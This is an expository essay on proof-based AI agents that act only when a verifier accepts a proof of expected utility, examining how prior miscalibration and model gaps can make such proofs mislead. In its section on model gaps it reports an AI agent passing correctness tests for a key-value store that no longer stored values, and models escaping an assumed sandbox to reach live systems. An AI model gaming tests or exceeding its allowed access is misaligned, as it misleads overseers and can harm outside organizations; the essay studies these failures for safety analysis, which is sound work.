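# Calibration of the prior: what connects a proof of expected utility to real outcomes

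## An agent that acts only on proofs, and the prior its proofs refer to

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities someone assigns to events and how often those events happen. AI safety researchers have proposed an agent that departs from a safe default only when it has a mathematical proof that the departure has at least as much expected utility. Expected utility is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's prior, which is its set of subjective probabilities. The proof can therefore be valid even if those probabilities are poorly calibrated.

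Take someone who is planning a long walk and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of rain. The walker's prior is the whole distribution over possible worlds and outcomes behind that figure, including the way it shifts with evidence. Dark clouds at the door might move the 30 to 60, and both numbers belong to the same prior. (Statisticians often keep the word for the state before any evidence comes in. The wider sense suits an agent that updates as it goes.)

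The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker who would rather not carry an umbrella on a sunny day but would rather have one in the rain. With invented numbers, a dry walk without the umbrella is worth 1, a dry walk with it 0.8, a wet walk with it 0.7 and a wet walk without it 0. At a 30 percent chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.77 and leaving it at home has 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70, so a walker who maximizes expected utility takes it.

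A single walk can't show whether 30 percent was a good estimate. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the events given a probability of 30 percent occur in the long run. Suppose that it rains on only one in ten of the days to which the walker gives 30 percent. Over many such walks, taking the umbrella averages 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.79, while going without it would average 0.90. The walker therefore chose the worse act, even though the walker's arithmetic was correct.

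### The suggester and the verifier

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described an agent that uses a proof where the walker uses a sum. They were interested in AI systems that rewrite themselves. Such a system and its future versions are part of the physical world, and it cannot assume that those versions will behave well. The agents in the paper therefore approve a change to themselves only if they can find a proof that the change is safe in a precise sense.

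The model is deliberately small. The agent makes one observation *o* and takes one action *a*, each from a finite set. An action covers outward behaviour, such as moving a robot's arm, and also the internal state in which the agent ends up, so rewriting its own program is just one more action. A function EU gives every pair of observation and action an expected utility between 0 and 1. A fallback policy gives a default action for every observation. The procedure then runs as follows:

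1. The agent makes its observation *o*.
2. The suggester, an intelligent component that the builders do not fully trust, looks for an improvement on the default action. It returns either an action *a* together with a formal proof, or an error value.
3. The verifier, a simple component, checks the proof. This is mechanical work: each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule.
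4. If the proof is valid, the agent takes *a*. If the proof is invalid, or if the suggester returned the error value, the agent takes the fallback action.

Not just any valid proof will do. Its last line has to be the target theorem:

$$EU(o, a) \ge EU(o, \mathrm{fallback}(o))$$

The proof must show that, given what the agent has observed, the suggested action has at least as much expected utility as the default action. It must be in a fixed formal theory, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

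For any observation, this agent either takes the fallback policy's action or takes an action that the theory proves has at least as much expected utility. Anyone who believes that the theory's theorems are true must therefore believe that the agent does no worse in expectation than its fallback policy. Fallenstein and Soares connect this to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's wish for systems that are probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive. The suggester is meant to make the agent probably beneficial. The fallback policy and the proof check are meant to make it almost certainly not destructive, since a fallback of "do nothing" is at least unlikely to destroy the world.

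The agent does not have to calculate EU and needs only a definition of the function in the language of set theory. This helps because calculating expected utility is infeasible in any rich environment. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, points out that the classical utility maximizer assumes unbounded computing power, since the agent would have to update its beliefs exactly and search an exponentially large space of possible histories. Proving that one quantity is at least as large as another can be far easier than calculating either.

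### What the theorem is a theorem about

The convenience comes at a price, and one sentence of the paper contains most of it. The function EU, Fallenstein and Soares write, "contains essentially all of our agent's model of the environment". They leave the function abstract. Written out in the ordinary way, with *w* running over the possible ways the world could go, it would be

$$EU(o, a) = \sum_w P(w \mid o, a)\, u(w)$$

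where *u* is the utility function and *P* is the prior, here already updated on the observation and on the supposition that the agent takes the action. Both are ingredients of a definition. A proof of the target theorem is a proof about whatever function results from them, in the same way that a proof about a polynomial is a proof about the coefficients somebody wrote down.

In the umbrella example, two walkers could have the same utilities, observation and verifier but different priors, one giving a 30 percent chance of rain and the other 10 percent. The first walker's suggester can supply a valid proof that taking the umbrella is at least as good as leaving it, and the second walker's can supply a valid proof of the reverse. The two theorems don't contradict each other, because each uses "EU" for expected utility under a different prior. Checking the proofs, however carefully, cannot show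 which walker lives in the drier town.

Believing that the agent is safe requires trusting both that what the formal theory proves is true and that the function in the theorem resembles the world. Mathematicians have examined ZFC for about a century, and few people worry that it proves falsehoods, but this record is no evidence that the function resembles the world. Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that it is unrealistic to have an agent reason about its environment through formal logic, even with a probability distribution over environments added. They defend the set-up on the grounds that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of a future version of the agent, and they expect many features of their analysis to carry over to systems that do not use formal proofs.

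Some proofs depend on the prior much less than others. Suppose the suggested action does at least as well as the fallback in every world in the model, and the choice between them does not affect which world is real. The inequality then holds whatever weights the prior gives the worlds. Replacing a subroutine with a faster one that has identical output might qualify. Such a proof still depends on the model's list of worlds and does not account for any world missing from it. The weights matter when the action is better in some worlds and worse in others, as is normal for actions that carry physical risk. In that case, how wrong the weights can be before the fallback is actually better depends on the margin the proof establishes between the two expected utilities. Errors in the prior also need not show up at random, because the suggester chooses which actions come up for proof.

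### Where physical chances enter

The prior might look like a background assumption that never appears in the proofs themselves. In the case that Fallenstein and Soares care about most, it appears as an explicit term. The agent considers an action *a* that will leave it running a new policy π′ at the next step. They write P′(*o*′) for the probability that the agent will next observe *o*′, and they add one special value, ∗, for the event that the Cartesian boundary is about to break down. The name goes back to Descartes, who held that the mind is a substance outside the physical world. Most formal models of AI put the agent in a similar position, touching its environment only through observations and actions. If the boundary breaks down, that description stops being accurate: what happens next is no longer a matter of the agent making an observation and executing the action that its policy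 prescribes. The expected utility of the rewrite then splits in two:

$$EU(o, a) = P'(*) \cdot EU'_* + \sum_{o'} P'(o') \cdot EU'(o', \pi'(o'))$$

The first term is the chance of breakdown times the utility to expect after a breakdown, and the rest is the ordinary case. To get the target theorem for the rewrite, the agent also has to prove that the new arrangement beats the old default even if the successor only ever takes its own default action:

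$$P'(*) \cdot EU'_* + \sum_{o'} P'(o') \cdot EU'(o', \mathrm{fallback}'(o')) \ge EU(o, \mathrm{fallback}(o))$$

The successor's default is the natural thing to reason about, because a successor of the same design leaves its default only with a proof in hand. (Whether the first agent can rely on its successor's proofs is a separate difficulty, which arises from Löb's theorem in logic and would remain if the prior were perfect.)

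Suppose, again with invented figures, that a breakdown is worth 0, the old fallback is worth 0.90, and the successor's fallback is worth 0.91 on average as long as the boundary holds. If P′(∗) is 0.005, the left side of the inequality is about 0.905 and the rewrite can proceed. If P′(∗) is 0.02, the left side is about 0.892, so the inequality is false and a sound theory contains no proof of it. Whether the agent rewrites itself therefore depends on which probability of breakdown the builders' definitions give, and set theory doesn't determine which value is right. If the builders enter 0.005 and the true figure is 0.02, the verifier will pass the rewrite on the basis of a proof with no errors in it.

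Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, gave the same term a more concrete reading. A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows for direct influence. The agent sits at one node, and one of its outputs is another node, where a successor might run. The target theorem takes the form

$$E[U \mid O = o,\ do(A := a)] \ge E[U \mid O = o,\ do(A := \mathrm{fallback}(o))]$$

where *do* marks a value that the agent sets by acting, as opposed to one that it merely observes. In the first version of the proof, Soares requires the agent to prove that if it writes the program π′ into the successor node, the node will behave like π′ with probability 1. He then calls this a very strong requirement, because cosmic rays, unexpected failures or other agents competing for control of the node could spoil the attempt. In the second version he drops the certainty. The agent now multiplies the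 probability that the write fails by the expected utility if it does, adds the corresponding product for success, and shows that the total is still at least what the old fallback offers. Near the end of the paper he identifies the two formalisms term by term, and the probability of a failed write is exactly P′(∗).

The proof combines the three hazards that Soares lists into a single probability, which an engineer could partly measure. Cosmic rays are the easiest hazard to estimate, since memory chips are plentiful and people can count the flipped bits. Nobody has a comparable count of rival agents seizing a node, and an "unexpected" failure is, almost by definition, one that the builders did not think to model.

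An agent can prove that the write succeeds in Botworld, a toy universe that Soares and Fallenstein designed. Botworld is a grid of squares with robots on them, and an agent that knows enough of the rules can show that a suitable action is certain to program another robot. It can do this because the rules are the whole physics of that universe and the agent has them as axioms, whereas the corresponding axioms for a computer in a building would be somebody's estimate.

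### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, the ancestor of these agents, has the same dependence. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The term "target theorem" comes from this work. The original target theorem states that switching to the new code now has strictly higher utility than keeping the old code and continuing to search. A relaxed version requires only that the utility be at least as high. Fallenstein and Soares note that their architecture becomes essentially a Gödel machine if its fallback policy is to keep choosing later actions by the same suggester-verifier procedure.

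Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, in the sense that starting it now beats waiting for any alternative that the search might find later. This optimality is relative to a utility function and a set of axioms that the builders supply. The axioms cover the hardware, the rewards and the environment as well as logic and probability. Schmidhuber suggests that the axioms about the environment might state only that it follows some computable probability distribution, or they might adopt his Speed Prior, which gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute. They might even describe an environment that is predictable in every detail. The optimality theorem assumes that the chosen axioms are consistent, but not that they are true. For example, an axiom that a certain processor never makes an error would be consistent even if the processor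 did make errors.

Schmidhuber argues that formal proof makes sense in an uncertain world because one can add the standard axioms for probability and expected reward. This is a good answer to the worry that one cannot prove theorems about probabilities, but it leaves open where the probabilities come from. He also accepts that all physical hardware is prone to error, and suggests that a probabilistic version of the machine may be the most realistic one. He adds that such a version avoids certain consistency problems, because a prediction with a probability below 1 need not produce a contradiction when the predicted observation does not occur.

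If the axioms give an event a chance of one in a thousand and it happens three times in a week, the proof system remains consistent and the old proofs remain valid. Consistency matters because every target theorem would follow from a contradiction. But this is less reassuring for anyone who has to rely on the machine, since the probability those proofs use may be wrong.

More recent work has moved away from proofs but still depends on a prior. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when agents that maximize expected utility directly would have no reason to modify themselves. It uses probabilities that represent the agent's subjective beliefs and assumes that self-modifications are certain to work. According to Demski's *understanding trust project update* (2026), a follow-up paper gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. That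 chance is closely related to P′(∗).

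## Working out how wrong the prior can be before the proof misleads

A proof can be a good guide to action even if the prior is somewhat wrong, as long as the error is small compared with the proved margin, which is the amount by which the action's expected utility provably exceeds the fallback's. To work out how small the error must be, we compare the prior with the true distribution, which would give the real frequencies of outcomes. The true distribution is unknown, but we can still work out what follows if the prior is within a certain distance of it.

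The most convenient distance here is total variation, defined as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021, *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*). If the walker's prior gives rain a 30 percent chance and the true figure is 10 percent, the total variation distance is 0.2. With more than two outcomes, compound events such as "rain or snow" count as well. Half the sum of the absolute differences over the individual outcomes gives the same number.

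### The bound, applied to both sides

Let *P* be the prior's distribution over worlds, given the observation and the action *a*, and let *Q* be the true distribution in the same circumstances. The error in the action's expected utility is

$$EU_P(a) - EU_Q(a) = \sum_w \bigl(P(w) - Q(w)\bigr)\,u(w)$$

Now throw away every term in which *Q*(*w*) is larger than *P*(*w*). Those terms are negative or zero, so the sum can only go up. Next, replace each remaining utility by 1. No utility exceeds 1, so the sum can only go up again. What remains is the prior's probability of a certain event minus the true probability of the same event, and by definition that is at most the total variation distance. Swapping *P* and *Q* covers the case in which the prior underrates the action. Writing TV(*a*) for the distance between the two distributions when the agent takes *a*, we get

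$$|EU_P(a) - EU_Q(a)| \le TV(a)$$

In the umbrella example, the bound is tight for one action and loose for the other. The 30 percent forecast undervalued leaving the umbrella at home by 0.20, the full total variation distance, because without an umbrella the utility varies between 0 and 1 with the weather. It undervalued taking the umbrella by only 0.02, because with one the utility varies only between 0.7 and 0.8. In general, the error for an action is at most the distance multiplied by the gap between the best and worst utilities the action might lead to.

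The target theorem compares two expected utilities, and the prior may be wrong about both. If *f* is the fallback action and *m* is the proved margin, then

$$EU_Q(a) - EU_Q(f) \ge m - TV(a) - TV(f)$$

*Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (Jewson, Smith and Holmes, 2018) gives the matching result for someone who picks the option that looks best under the model. If the total variation distance between the model and the true distribution is at most ε and utilities are bounded by 1, that choice loses at most 2ε of expected utility compared with the best choice under the true distribution. As before, the factor of 2 arises because the model may overrate the chosen option by ε and underrate the better one by ε.

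The target theorem of Fallenstein and Soares doesn't require a margin, so *m* may be zero. With no margin, an error of any size in the prior can make the fallback the better choice, unless the action does at least as well in every possible world. Schmidhuber requires strictly higher utility, but this hardly helps, because an advantage of one part in a trillion is enough to meet the requirement. Builders who want protection against errors in the prior have to add *m* to the right-hand side of the theorem and choose a value larger than the errors they expect.

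A proof can mislead because the prior underrates the fallback, even if it does not overrate the action. Suppose the fallback is leaving the umbrella at home. The prior slightly underrated taking the umbrella, and the proof misled entirely because the prior gave the fallback too low an expected utility. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make an agent safe with a pessimistic prior, because raising the probability of disaster under every option also lowers the fallback's expected utility. If it lowers the fallback's by more than the action's, the agent will be able to justify more departures from its safe default by proof.

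### A one-in-a-million catastrophe

Suppose that an agent runs a piece of industrial plant. Its fallback is to leave the settings alone, which has a utility of 0.9990. The suggester proposes new settings, which have a utility of 0.9995 if they work and 0 if they end in catastrophe. The prior gives catastrophe a probability of one in a million. Then

$$EU_P(a) = 0.999999 \times 0.9995 + 0.000001 \times 0 \approx 0.999499$$

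and the proved margin is about 0.0005. (The utilities crowd together near 1 because of the scale. If 0 stands for losing nearly everything, ordinary improvements have to fit into a narrow band at the top.)

The break-even probability is the chance of catastrophe *q* at which the action and the fallback have equal expected utility:

$$(1 - q) \times 0.9995 = 0.9990, \qquad q = \frac{0.0005}{0.9995} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}000}$$

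The action is therefore still worth taking if the prior understates the chance of catastrophe by a factor of 500, although almost none of its advantage remains. If the prior understates it by a factor of 1,000, the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and the action is worth about 0.9985. That is about 0.0005 less than the fallback, a shortfall equal to the advantage calculated in the proof.

Someone holding this proof only needs to establish that the true chance is below 1 in 2,000, which takes far less data than confirming the one-in-a-million figure. However, a 500-fold error is still small in absolute terms here. The total variation distance between one in a million and 1 in 2,000 is just under 0.0005, so the bound and the exact calculation nearly agree, and an error of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to reverse the verdict.

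### Which probabilities the verdict turns on

The prior only has to meet the bound for the quantities that affect the utility of either option. Wright and Smith (2018), in *Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness*, point out that an error in expected utility depends only on the total variation in the distribution of the utility function's inputs, which are usually a small part of the model. Meeting the bound for the whole prior would be hopeless, because a distribution over detailed possible worlds would have to give every event, including tomorrow's rain and next year's copper price, a probability that is right to within 0.0005.

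Even the probabilities that matter can have very different tolerances. Suppose the plant example had a third possible outcome, a minor fault that leaves the utility at 0.9980, and the prior gave it a 1 percent chance. A fault lowers the utility by 0.0015 compared with success, so its probability would have to be about one in three to use up the margin. The prior could be wrong by 30 percentage points about the fault without changing the verdict, but an error of a tenth of a percentage point about the catastrophe would change it. It therefore makes sense to work out how far each probability in the proof would have to move to reverse the inequality before asking whether the prior is calibrated in general.

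Wright and Smith recommend something similar for Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network represents a large distribution as a diagram of variables, each with a table of its probabilities given the variables that feed into it. They define the *diameter* of a table as the largest total variation distance between any two of its rows, which measures how strongly the inputs affect the output. If the table itself is right, an error in the distribution of its inputs is multiplied by at most the diameter. In one of their examples, two experts disagree about drought and rainfall by 0.125 in total variation. The table for the condition of trees has a diameter of 0.7, so their forecasts for the trees can differ by at most 0.0875, and in fact differ by 0.0555. After a few such tables, little of the disagreement remains, because the diameters multiply. But the table for river flow has a diameter of 0.98,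 so almost all of an error can pass through it. Modellers can use the products of diameters to decide where to spend their time with the experts, and Wright and Smith advise starting with the tables closest to the quantities of interest.

This advice is harder to apply to catastrophes. Wright and Smith, and Jewson and colleagues, prefer total variation to the more usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the logarithms of probabilities and so reacts strongly to errors in very small ones. Experts estimate small probabilities worst, data sets contain least evidence about them, and in many decisions they hardly matter. Jewson and colleagues give the example of a treatment regime, where treating most patients correctly is likely to count for more than a few extreme cases. In the plant example, however, the loss from the rare event is about 2,000 times the gain from success. Total variation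 still gives the right answer, but the decision now depends on one of the probabilities that people find hardest to estimate.

Errors that affect both options equally matter much less, and the two-sided bound overstates them. Suppose a flood would destroy the plant whatever its settings, and the prior gives the flood a chance of 1 in 1,000 when the true chance is 2 in 1,000. The bound subtracts 0.001 for the action and another 0.001 for the fallback, a total of four times the margin. But both expected utilities fall together, so the difference between them shrinks by only about 0.1%. A proof checker who finds the bound too pessimistic can often get a less pessimistic one by using the difference between the two utilities in each world.

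### Errors over many steps

The bound uses distances measured after the agent has updated on its observation, and these can be much larger than the distances before. Suppose that an alarm goes off on one day in 10,000, and that the prior and the true distribution agree about silent days but disagree completely about what the alarm means. Before the day starts, the total variation distance between them is at most 0.0001. Once the alarm sounds, it is 1. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the distance after updating, averaged over the observations that the true distribution produces, is at most twice the distance before, so such large increases must be rare. But this average doesn't rule out a distance of 1 on the day of the alarm, when the agent may have to act.

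They then ask how much an agent loses by acting on a wrong prior many times in a row. Their agent faces a row of options with unknown average payoffs, like a gambler in front of several slot machines, and makes *H* choices. It uses Thompson sampling, which means that at every step it draws one possible set of payoffs at random from its updated prior and picks the option that is best in that draw. If *B* is the largest possible gap between the best and worst average payoffs, the total reward with the wrong prior differs from the total with the right one by at most

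$$2H^2 \cdot TV \cdot B$$

where TV is the distance between the two priors at the start. One factor of *H* comes from the number of opportunities to go wrong. Each step adds at most twice the original distance to the chance that the agent's history departs from the one it would have had with the right prior. The other factor comes from the stakes, since a departure can affect the reward at all *H* steps. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct pairs of priors for which the loss is close to *H*² times the distance, divided by two, so in the worst case no cleverer analysis can remove the square.

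The plant example behaves the same way if the agent faces it repeatedly and a catastrophe also wipes out the utility of every later step. If we add up utility over all the steps and compare always using the new settings with always using the old ones, the total gain from success grows in proportion to *H*. The expected loss grows roughly as *H*²/2 times the chance of catastrophe per step, because an early catastrophe wipes out nearly all the utility. The break-even probability therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/*H*.

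| Steps | Break-even chance of catastrophe per step | Factor by which the prior's one in a million may be too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
| 10 | about 1 in 11,000 | 90 |
| 100 | about 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

At a thousand steps, any error in the prior could make the proof misleading. Anyone reading a proof with a margin of 0.0005 therefore needs to know whether its utilities cover the agent's whole future or only the next step.

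The simulation lemma is a closely related result in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward. It concerns errors in a model of how each state leads to the next, rather than errors in the starting prior. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the lemma's bound on the loss also grows with the square of the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves on this by showing that the usual proofs overestimate how errors in probability compound. For example, if each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going off course, adding the chances gives 100 percent after 1,000 steps, but the actual chance is 63 percent. The correction is negligible while the accumulated chance is small, which is the only case in which the proof is worth trusting.

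I would not carry the formula for Thompson sampling straight over to a suggester and verifier.

The bound covers algorithms whose choices shift only a little when their beliefs shift a little. Simchowitz and colleagues note that no such bound holds for an algorithm that always picks a particular option if the prior gives it any chance of being best. A verifier can be similarly sensitive, because a minute change in one probability can turn a provable inequality into a false one. The single-step bound still applies to each accepted action, but the total over a long run depends on how the actions affect one another.

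### Calibration is a weaker demand

A prior that is close to the true distribution in total variation is nearly right about each case, whereas a calibrated prior only has to be right about groups of cases. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, illustrates the difference with a forecaster who ignores all the evidence and always states the overall frequency. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecast of 30 percent every day, including days when the sky is black, is perfectly calibrated.

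In the plant example, suppose the prior gives every accepted action a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, but in fact one action in a hundred has a 1 in 100 chance and the rest are completely safe. Over many actions, catastrophes occur at the stated rate of 1 in 10,000, so the prior is calibrated, and the average action is better than the fallback by about 0.0004. But each dangerous action has 20 times the break-even probability of catastrophe and is worse than the fallback by about 0.0095, even though its proof looks exactly like the proof for a safe action.

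What calibration does guarantee is the total. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives a short proof that needs no true distribution at all. Let *p*ᵢ be the stated chance of catastrophe for the *i*-th accepted action, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. The utility actually received over *n* actions is

$$\sum_i (1 - y_i) \times 0.9995 = 0.9995 \times \Bigl(n - \sum_i y_i\Bigr)$$

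If the stated chances add up to the number of catastrophes, we can replace each *y*ᵢ with *p*ᵢ, and the result is the sum of the expected utilities. So the prior gives the right total even though it doesn't indicate which actions will fail.

This works because every catastrophe in the example is equally bad. When the stakes vary, Höltgen requires the totals to match separately within each group of events that have equal utility. Otherwise a prior could predict the right number of failures while the failures fell mostly on the most valuable equipment. To compare two policies, he requires the predictions for both to be calibrated this way. This brings back the fallback's side of the theorem, which is awkward because nobody observes what the fallback would have done when the agent did something else.

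*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) sums up the benefits of calibration as "no surprises" and "no regrets". "No surprises" means that the average loss matches what the forecasts predicted, and "no regrets" means that no other rule for turning the forecasts into decisions would have done better on average. The second guarantee covers only rules that rely on the forecasts alone. In the example above, a rule that rejected only the dangerous one percent of actions would do better, but it would need information that the prior's single figure of 1 in 10,000 doesn't contain. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) warns against reading its version of the guarantee as a promise about individual decisions.

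An average also requires a series of actions. A company that operates thousands of similar machines can reasonably accept a bad result on one in exchange for better results overall. If a single catastrophe would end the series, the actions needed to reach the good average may never happen, so the person approving the next action has more reason to care about that action's own probability of catastrophe.

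### What the model leaves out

So far we have assumed that the prior includes every possible world but gives them the wrong weights. If it leaves out a world, the total variation distance is at least that world's true probability. In the plant example, omitting a kind of catastrophe with a true chance of 1 in 1,000 is therefore enough to make the proof misleading, and no calculation within the model can supply that probability.

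*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between a model of the environment and the real world the *model gap*. The paper is about software produced by AI agents, where an evaluator checks a program against its requirements under a model of the conditions in which it will run. A formal proof can show that the program meets the requirements in every situation that the model includes. Proving the program correct against a formal specification of the real world wouldn't remove the gap, because the specification would be another model that could differ from the real world. Real-world testing can narrow the gap but can't close it in general, because some conditions are too dangerous or expensive to try and others do not exist yet.

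In one example, an AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. The agent's version ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated its test values in a predictable way, so the program could recreate them when asked. This happened partly because nobody had thought to include storing the values in the requirements, and partly because of a model gap, since real users save values that no program can predict.

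Krentsel and colleagues also describe security exercises in which Anthropic's Claude models were supposed to have no internet access. In three of 141,006 runs, a misconfigured environment let the models reach the internet, and they got into the live systems of three organizations. An environment model that assumes isolation gives this event a probability of zero. It happened in about 1 in 47,000 runs, so the error is tiny in total variation but infinite as a ratio. Whether this error matters depends, as before, on the margin and on how bad the event would be.

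The gap closes in some bounded cases. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, one can list all 65,536 pairs of inputs and prove, under fixed rules of Boolean logic, that the output is right for each. Krentsel and colleagues accept that this proof leaves no gap, but only for the correctness of the output. Covering the circuit's timing or its behaviour in the heat requires a larger model, which may have gaps of its own.

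Builders may soon use an AI system to write the model as well. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving five large language models written descriptions of situations and asking for formal models with explicit players, states, actions and transition probabilities. The researchers had written their own reference models for nine simple games. Each language model tried each of these games three times, for a total of 135 attempts.

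A mechanical audit passed 134 of the 135 generated models. It checked, among other things, that each model would run, that its probabilities added up to one and that its states and actions were consistent. Only 28 matched the reference exactly. The mean score was 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards reproducing the reference's structure and penalizes adding to it. Most of the errors in the games were extra structure. In one bidding game, Claude Opus 5 invented bid levels that the instructions had ruled out and produced a model with 101 states, while the reference was compact. In more open-ended situations, four of the five language models tended to leave things out instead.

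About four in five of the models differed from the reference, but they would not necessarily have led to wrong decisions. Djaffal and colleagues acknowledge that several formal models of one situation can be reasonable, and their score penalizes harmless differences. For instance, splitting one state into two equivalent ones lowers the score but leaves every expected utility unchanged. They did not measure the effect on planning. Still, 99 of the 107 inexact models had a different number of end states from the reference. In a model of a physical system, a missing end state could well be the catastrophe, and a suggester could then supply a flawless proof that covers only the remaining states.

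## Why a prior cannot vouch for its own calibration

An agent that can prove theorems about expected utility can also prove theorems about its own forecasts. In 1982 Dawid proved something very close to the claim that such forecasts are calibrated. His theorem holds for every prior, including absurd ones, so a person who has a proof about an action cannot use the theorem to establish that the prior behind it is calibrated.

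### Dawid's theorem

Dawid considers a forecaster who works day by day. Each day the forecaster looks at everything observed so far and gives a probability for some event on the next day, such as rain. All these probabilities come from the forecaster's prior, a single distribution *P* over everything that might ever be observed. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if it rains on day *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The forecast is then

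$$p_i = P(y_i = 1 \mid \text{everything known on day } i-1)$$

To check the forecasts, we pick a set of days and compare the average forecast with the proportion of those days on which it rained. The set could be all days, every Tuesday, the days after a storm, or the days with a forecast close to 30 percent. Dawid requires that the decision to include a day use only what the forecaster knew when making that day's forecast. He calls a rule that meets this condition an admissible selection. Without it, a critic could pick only the days that turned out dry and make even a good forecaster look bad.

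Let ξᵢ be 1 if the rule selects day *i* and 0 otherwise, and let *n*ₖ be the number of days selected up to day *k*. For any admissible selection, if *n*ₖ grows without limit, then with probability 1 under *P*

$$\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \xi_i\,(y_i - p_i) \to 0$$

So the forecaster is certain that the average forecast and the observed frequency will converge. Selecting the days with forecasts near 30 percent gives ordinary calibration as a special case. The event may also change from day to day, and the forecaster may choose it. For an agent that acts on proofs, it could be "the action accepted today ends in an accident", provided that whoever picks the actions knows no more than the prior has taken into account. (A better-informed suggester breaks this condition.)

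The proof treats forecasting as a fair game. A forecast is, by definition, the average value of *y*ᵢ under *P* given what is known, so under *P* the expected error *y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ is always zero. Mathematicians call a running total of such errors a martingale. An admissible selection resembles a gambler's system for deciding which rounds to bet on, and no system that uses only past rounds can make a fair game favourable. Dawid divides the error on the *n*-th selected day by *n* and adds up the results. The variance of a single error is at most 1/4, so the variance of the sum never exceeds

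$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{24} \approx 0.41$$

A martingale with bounded variance converges with probability 1. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

### A guarantee available to every prior

Every probability in that argument is a probability under *P*, and the argument doesn't depend on the actual weather. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, imagines someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, which means roughly that no combination of bets the person considers fair is bound to lose. Dawid's theorem therefore applies, and the person is certain of being calibrated, though Kadane expects the forecasts to prove wrong within days. An agent with the same prior could prove the same theorem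 about itself in ZFC, and the proof would pass the verifier. An agent can produce this proof whether its prior is good or bad, so having the proof is not evidence about the quality of the prior.

Experience does not reduce this certainty either. Suppose that each day the forecaster names a temperature that it gives tomorrow's maximum a 50 percent chance of exceeding, and the maximum exceeds it on 80 of the first 100 days. Under *P*, these outcomes are equivalent to 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the chance of 80 or more heads is about one in two billion. Yet on day 101 the coherent forecaster names a temperature and again gives exactly 50 percent, making no allowance for having been wrong so often.

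The certainty is justified if the prior is a mixture of hypotheses that gives some positive weight, however small, to the true distribution. Any event with a prior probability of 0 then also has a true probability of 0, and long-run miscalibration is such an event. But this replaces the question of calibration with the question of whether the model includes the true distribution, which is the model gap again. We also can't tell from this argument how long the long run might be.

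Dawid saw the theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence. Many Bayesians accept what Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule, that nothing possible should have probability zero. The rule needs an exception for events like a dart landing on one exact point of a board, which a reasonable person can ignore. Miscalibration can't be ignored, because real forecasters are routinely miscalibrated, yet a coherent forecaster must give his own miscalibration probability zero. Dawid concluded that a forecaster should treat his distribution as tentative and repair or replace it when it fails. He admitted that such repairs are incoherent, because the forecaster ends up with two different probabilities for the same event on the same evidence. He also saw no guarantee that they would help.

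Kadane accepted the theorem and didn't find its conclusion unreasonable. To have a complete distribution *P*, a person would have to decide in advance how to respond to every possible run of data and every future discovery in meteorology. Someone who had done this would have no reason to change their plan on seeing one of those runs, but he added that no human being could do it. The builders of an agent have to write down such a distribution without having thought through every case in it, so Dawid's advice to keep it under suspicion is even more useful to them.

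### Forecasts made without feedback

The theorem requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before making later forecasts. Suppose an engineer must give failure probabilities for 1,000 new valves before anyone has tested one. She thinks the batch is equally likely to be sound, in which case 1 percent will fail, or flawed, in which case 21 percent will. Her probability for each valve is therefore 11 percent. But she is nearly certain that the observed frequency will be close to either 1 percent or 21 percent, so she is nearly certain that her forecasts will be miscalibrated. If she saw the results one at a time, her forecasts would soon move towards the right figure and Dawid's theorem would apply.

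Kadane and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein worked out the general condition in 1982. For a set of events whose order doesn't matter, a coherent forecaster without feedback expects to be calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. Dawid reports a similar argument by J. M. Harrison that people unsure of their own calibration should never regard two events as independent, because the same fallible person assessed both. An agent that gets many actions approved before seeing any of the outcomes is in the engineer's position. All the proofs may rest on the same mistaken assumption, and the accidents it causes will not average out.

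### No prior is calibrated on every sequence

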